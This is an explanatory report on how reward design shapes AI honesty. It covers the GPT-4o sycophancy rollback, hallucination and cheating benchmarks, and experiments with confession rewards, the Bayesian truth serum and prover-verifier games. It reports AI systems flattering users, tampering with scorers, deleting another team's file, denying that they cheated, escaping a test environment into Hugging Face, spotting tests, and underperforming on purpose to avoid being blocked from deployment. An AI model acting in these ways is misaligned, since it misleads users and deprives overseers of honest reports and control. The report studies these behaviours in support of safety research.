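On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

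OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The longer account of 2 May said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

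Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The penalised objective shows how that can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement with a user's mistake, and that each of three changes narrows this gap by 0.2. With any two of the changes, the correction still scores 0.1 higher. With all three, agreement scores 0.1 higher. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum is 14% agreement with two changes and 54% with three. A team that tested the changes singly or in pairs would have seen sycophancy fall below the starting 30% every time.

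Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not require a sycophancy test before release. Its tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

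The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The fixed tests were independent of the clicks but didn't measure the relevant behavior. Williams and colleagues had found the same problem with standard sycophancy tests in their simulations.

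OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let users who wanted to give feedback try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in training. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but it would give people more time to find out whether the advice was good.

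This is the clearest public case in which a developer traced a fault partly to user approval. There is strong evidence that the update caused the fault, since the earlier version was more balanced, but much weaker evidence about how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the click reward while keeping the other changes. It also did not identify the main reward that the clicks had weakened. If that was a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, the case shows a conflict between users' approval and annotators' approval, and we can learn little from it about checkers. Neither account reports any effect on factual accuracy or calibration.

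### How often models guess

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning model o3 reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. The newer model also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%, because it attempted more of the questions. People commonly took such figures as a sign that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code makes models bluff about facts.

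A broader test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis allows comparisons between developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original form, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer. Models must answer from memory, without a search tool, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A language model then compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

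If a model gives $i$ incorrect answers and $p$ partly correct ones, and declines $a$ questions, its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, answers 2 partly and declines 18. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, although only 20% of its replies were wrong. A model that got 95 right and 5 wrong would have a rate of 100%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, so readers also need its accuracy to know how often users would see an error.

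The firm also reports a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. In 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones, and revising some that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the new total as 3,000. The table combines results from both versions, with each model at a high or maximum reasoning setting. The number of wrong answers in the last column is derived from the other two figures.

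| | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 1.1 | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Before 1.1 | 50% | 15% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | – | 59% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2 |

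The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which doesn't give the model's accuracy but ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2. The other rates on version 1.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its rate and its net score of 48.

Rates from different versions of the question set aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% on the older questions, and a month later it was 4% on the new ones. One possible reason is that many of Argon's few wrong answers on the older set were to faulty questions.

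A model with a low rate of wrong answers may also give fewer right ones. Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 got about 7 more right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses more than about 0.6, Carbon is the better model to ask. Carbon also beats the more cautious Argon unless the penalty is about 4 points or more. The test's instructions don't state a penalty, so a model that answers when it is only 30% sure hasn't broken any explicit rule. Some wrong answers are sincere mistakes rather than guesses.

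#### What the spread says about checkers

These are all reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Their rates on version 1.1 range from 4% to 59%, so training on checkers does not simply produce bluffing, which would make all the rates high. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, it fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the older test, OpenAI's rate fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which still guessed on about half of the questions it missed.

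This counts against the simple rule, but it doesn't show that plain 0-or-1 scoring is harmless. Google may have trained its models with a penalty for errors, a reward for accurate confidence or a supply of unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues greatly raised refusals in most of their models by training them with unanswerable questions. We'd expect this spread among products if answer-only scoring encourages guessing and some developers have done more than others to correct it. The spread would also fit large differences in how much the companies use checkers, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each one uses them.

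Benchmarks may have given developers a reason to make models guess less. Kalai and colleagues complained that nearly all the popular ones gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis now gives credit for declining to answer in its main ranking of models, where accuracy on factual questions counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. With those weights, Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 available points, Argon 9.6 and Opus 5.5 only 9.0, even though Opus answered the most questions correctly.

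A developer's own figures can differ widely from independent ones. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the hallucination rate on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the edits were fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of about 50% for Astra. That rate leaves out right answers, but this explains only part of the gap, since Astra gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions on the older test. OpenAI's test must have used easier questions, different conditions or another definition of hallucination, so a reader can't use one company's "hallucination rate" to check another's.

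### How often models cheat

A model can be candid about what it doesn't know and still cheat on a task, or the other way round. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) cheat to complete ordinary work. The company puts each model through 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which the model cheated for each scenario, and averages the results. It keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. By early December it had tested 20 models.

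Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This definition of cheating is broader than exploiting a flawed checker, because it includes harmful shortcuts that an agent could also take in a job that nobody scores.

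These selected results come mostly from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's own page.

| | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
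| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse.

The averages don't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. With 25 scenarios, a model would score 4% whether it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or in 4% of the runs of each scenario. A business would want to know which kind of model it was getting, since it could guard against one known weakness much more easily than an occasional lapse on any task.

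GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, yet it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, more than any other model in the version 1.1 comparison above. Whatever OpenAI did to discourage cheating evidently didn't carry over to guessing. Neither figure is a general measure of the model's honesty, and it would be a mistake to expect one kind of reward to explain both.

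*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that all five of the leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

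The institute's result is consistent with Gray Swan's low rates, because a model can cheat without cheating often. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 125 independent runs. The tasks and models also differed, and cybersecurity work may make a forbidden approach look like part of the job.

The denials are arguably worse than the cheating, because a developer who asks a model what it did would get a false answer. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence about whether it followed the rules. The denials aren't necessarily lies, since a model may not represent what it did as cheating.

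### Better values, better checkers or better test-spotting

A developer could have reduced cheating in several ways, which would produce the same low score on Gray Swan's test and different behaviour elsewhere.

The most reassuring explanation is that the model has learned not to cheat even when cheating would be rewarded. If so, it would behave well in unfamiliar settings, including ones with a loophole its developer never thought of. Gray Swan's private scenarios give this explanation some support, because a model can't have memorised them. They are weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on similar environments of its own.

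Better checkers could also explain the low rates without any change in the models' values. In the train experiment, the model that Helff and colleagues trained on the renamed check never developed a shortcut, because listing names never earned a reward. If OpenAI and Anthropic closed most of the loopholes in their coding environments, their models may have had little practice at cheating, and might still learn to cheat if further training rewarded it. Developers can also have a language model read the record of each run and take away the reward when it finds cheating. In that case, the low rate would partly result from a judge's opinion, and we could infer even less from it about training on checkers alone.

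The least reassuring possibility is that models recognise the tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test even when its scenarios are private. In the small experiment described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

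Recognising tests can't be the whole explanation. Grok 4.7 is a capable model that scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' test of long office tasks, yet it cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. Either it didn't notice it was being tested, or it noticed and cheated anyway. A model needs both the ability to recognise a test and some disposition to behave well in one, and the disposition must come from training.

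User reports are anecdotal, but they offer a check that doesn't depend on staged scenarios. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra to watch for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Mowshowitz finds the model very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", even when that isn't what the user wanted, and says it often expands a task beyond the request.

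This impression is compatible with a cheating rate of 0.8% if the two measure different things. An agent that pads its work to impress a grader hasn't tampered with a scorer or crossed a boundary, so Gray Swan might well count the run as clean. Højmark and colleagues would call the padding reward-seeking if it depended on what the model believed about its grader. If the grader is a language model giving an opinion, the habit is at least as much evidence of training on approval as of training on checkers. One commentator's impression can't establish any of this, but padding is a fault that a count of broken rules would miss.

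Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use would help distinguish between the explanations. If cheating were equally rare in both, the model's ability to recognize tests would probably not explain the low rate. But developers would have to find the cheating in ordinary use, where nobody has deliberately placed a loophole and recorded where it is. The models that the UK institute tested mostly would not admit to cheating, which is one reason developers have tried rewarding models for admitting their faults.

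## Experiments that reward honesty separately from success

When a single score covers everything a model writes, admitting a fault can lower its reward. Several groups have therefore tried scoring honesty, or something close to it, separately from success. Their results are relevant to what causes dishonesty. If adding a separate reward for candour to the original reward makes a model more honest, then the dishonesty came from what the original score covered, and the same kind of grader could have taught honesty or dishonesty. Rewards for calibrated confidence follow the same idea, but a user can't learn from a confidence figure that the model ignored an instruction or tampered with a test.

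### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to report on its own answers. After each answer, a system message prompts the model to list every requirement the answer should have met, stated or implied, assess whether it met each one, and note any uncertainties. One reward covers the answer as usual. A separate reward model scores only the report, judging its completeness and accuracy without an answer key.

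Suppose a model cheats and earns a reward of 1 for its answer. Confessing might cut that reward to 0 if a single score covers both the answer and the confession. If honesty is scored separately, the model keeps the 1 and can earn another 1 for an honest report.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved 10% of the time. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

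The separate reward isn't meant to improve the answers, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In one experiment, the answers got worse. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as 12, 18 and 12 words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. In some cases, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge missed more and more of the failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model confessed more often as training went on, eventually in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

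#### Why a weak judge can teach candour

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model might fool the judge in its answer but not in its report. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking has the higher expected reward. Denying the trick in the report might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead admit it and show how it worked, which is easy to verify. Admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time.

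This incentive could be strong under the penalised objective. If the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a response without one 50% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of confessing by $e^{(0.9-0.5)/0.1}$, or about 55. A model that started out confessing 50% of the time would then confess 98% of the time.

The same calculation predicts failure when the judge can't recognise the fault. Suppose the tampering is so subtle that the judge believes a denial 99% of the time, and so hard to explain that it accepts an honest account only 95% of the time. Confessions would then fall from 50% to 40%. The model could do better by confessing something trivial and leaving out the tampering. It would then be the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about, which reports whatever the judge would have concluded. A judge's opinion can therefore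 teach honesty about faults that are easy to prove once someone points them out, but probably not about faults the judge can't recognise even then.

#### What training changed

For the experiment with the weak judge, OpenAI doesn't report an important comparison, a run with the same judge but no reward for confessing. Confessions might have become more accurate without that reward, because a model that has learned a trick may also get better at recognising it.

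Barak and colleagues compared reports before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly accurate even before training. When it had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often recorded a failed objective instead of saying it was unsure. This makes the reports more useful, but it isn't clear evidence of greater honesty, because a model that writes "unsure" may not have checked, in which case training made it more thorough.

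On one test, the reports seemed to get worse. The model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted to the wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, which seems generous, since a developer would most need to know the motive. They also acknowledge that a model may answer the report's questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

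Fine-tuning on examples can also teach models to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned, the models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives, even if the prompt pressed them to conceal those objectives. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li later found that the method made models give more wrong answers to questions like those in the training data. This is probably because half of the training conversations began with a lie. OpenAI's method doesn't require wrong answers in training, but the same parameters produce both the answer and the report, so training one could still affect the other.

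### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

A judge who can't tell whether a statement is true may still be able to reward honesty by comparing many statements. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If a share $\bar x$ of respondents give an answer, and the geometric mean of their predictions for it is $\bar y$, each person who gave it earns

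$$\log\frac{\bar x}{\bar y}$$

A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of question. On the first kind, 80% of respondents privately think the answer is "no", and on the second, 40% do. Nobody knows which kind they are facing, but their own opinion is a clue. Someone who thinks "no" has a two-thirds chance of facing the first kind, and so predicts that 67% will say "no". Someone who thinks "yes" predicts 50%. If everyone else is honest, the answers earn these amounts:

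| | First kind of question | Second kind | Average for someone who thinks "no" | Average for someone who thinks "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "no" | +0.24 | −0.34 | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| Saying "yes" | −0.59 | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.11 |

Both do better by saying what they think. People who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so they also expect it to be more common than the whole group predicts. The calculation doesn't use the right answer.

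Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied this to a 3-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, and 64 answers sampled from the model served as the respondents. The combined score was the reward in GRPO. After training, adding the user's opinion changed 4% of answers on 100 test questions, down from 23%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 points.

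They also trained copies on each part of the score alone, and one on correctness. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Correctness, from an answer key | −18 | +17 |
| Accurate predictions only | −14 | +11 |
| Surprisingly common answers only | +24 | −29 |

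The correctness row matters most for the comparison between judges and checkers. Unlike most RLVR prompts, these included users' opinions, and an ordinary 0-or-1 correctness reward greatly reduced the model's tendency to follow them, without a separate reward for honesty. This result comes from one training run of one small model.

The last two rows weaken the theoretical explanation. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model much worse, because nothing kept its predictions accurate. Rewarding only predictions worked nearly as well as the full score, although the prediction reward doesn't depend on the model's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but one of their untested suggestions is that the prompt itself discouraged agreement by telling the model it would earn more for an answer that was more common than expected.

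The results also depended on the model. With the ordinary prompt, sycophancy barely changed or rose slightly in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, though Qwen had little to begin with. It fell by 9 points in a Phi model, but only after the researchers used the right answers to choose a checkpoint by hand. Their planned rule would have picked a checkpoint that gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion. Training with the truth serum also took about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples.

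The proof that sycophantic answers earn less assumes that each response acts like a person with a private opinion and shared background beliefs, and that the group is large. It also assumes that sycophancy occurs at random and affects only the answer, never the prediction. Even under these assumptions, the proof compares average rewards and doesn't show that training will make sycophancy rarer. In practice, the prompt asked the model to predict what percentage of *people* would say "true", while the reward compared that prediction with the model's own 64 answers.

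Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related reward that doesn't ask models for predictions. A small model estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without and then with a second model's answer as a reference. If the estimate doubles from 20% to 40%, the second model earns $\log 2$, or 0.69. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, then used these scores to choose answer pairs for DPO. Training on those pairs restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, and comparing answers had the greatest advantage where a judge's own opinion was least reliable.

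### Rewarding solutions that others can check

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied right answers that people can't easily check. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correctness, which gave it no incentive to keep its solutions readable. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

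They then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned from an answer key to predict whether solutions were correct. The larger model, the prover, had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, a new verifier trained on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and a new prover then trained against that verifier.

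Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for its group. The helpful prover earns +0.8 if the solution is right and −0.8 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover earns the reverse. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, so the helpful prover can earn more for a persuasive wrong solution than for an unpersuasive right one. The researchers also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

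Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, but it solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The sneaky prover's errors seemed to become harder for people to spot. However, that result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

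Wen and colleagues found that rewarding persuasive answers could make people worse at catching errors. The prover-verifier result suggests that rewarding persuasion doesn't have to be harmful if the reward also depends on correctness and the verifier keeps learning from attempts to fool it. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only persuasion, people's judgements did not significantly improve, though this result comes from the same flawed pilot. The prover-verifier method worked when the verifier used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation, but training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

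Later work may have avoided the loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answers. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver alone and 56.9% after rewriting, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary game. But the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

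### What each method needs from its grader

Only the confession experiments leave the original reward in place and add another for honesty, so they test most directly whether the scoring was at fault. The truth serum replaces the original reward, and the prover-verifier game combines correctness and persuasion in one score.

| | What the grader needs | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
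| Confessions | The ability to verify an admission, but no answer key | Deny faults the judge can't see, or confess only minor ones |
| Bayesian truth serum | Many varied answers and predictions, but no answer key | Give the same answer every time, or reverse every answer |
| Prover-verifier games | An answer key and a verifier of suitable size | Make errors that the verifier overlooks |

A model that reversed every answer would earn as much reward as an honest one, because the truth serum measures how much the answers reveal about what the model thinks, and consistently reversed answers reveal just as much. Mytsyk and colleagues expect that training won't lead to this, because models start out mostly truthful and any mixture of honest and reversed answers earns less. A model that gives the same answer every time earns nothing once it also predicts that answer, but it can earn reward until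 its predictions catch up. Two of their runs collapsed to a single answer in this way.

The methods also treat sincere mistakes differently. Suppose a model believes that every fourth year is a leap year, and so counts 25 from 1801 to 1900. In a confession, it would honestly report that it had answered correctly, and a judge with the same misconception would accept the report. The truth serum would reward "25" if that answer were more common than the model predicted. The prover-verifier game would mark the solution wrong, and the verifier could learn to notice when the century rule is missing, but only because someone had already supplied the right answer.
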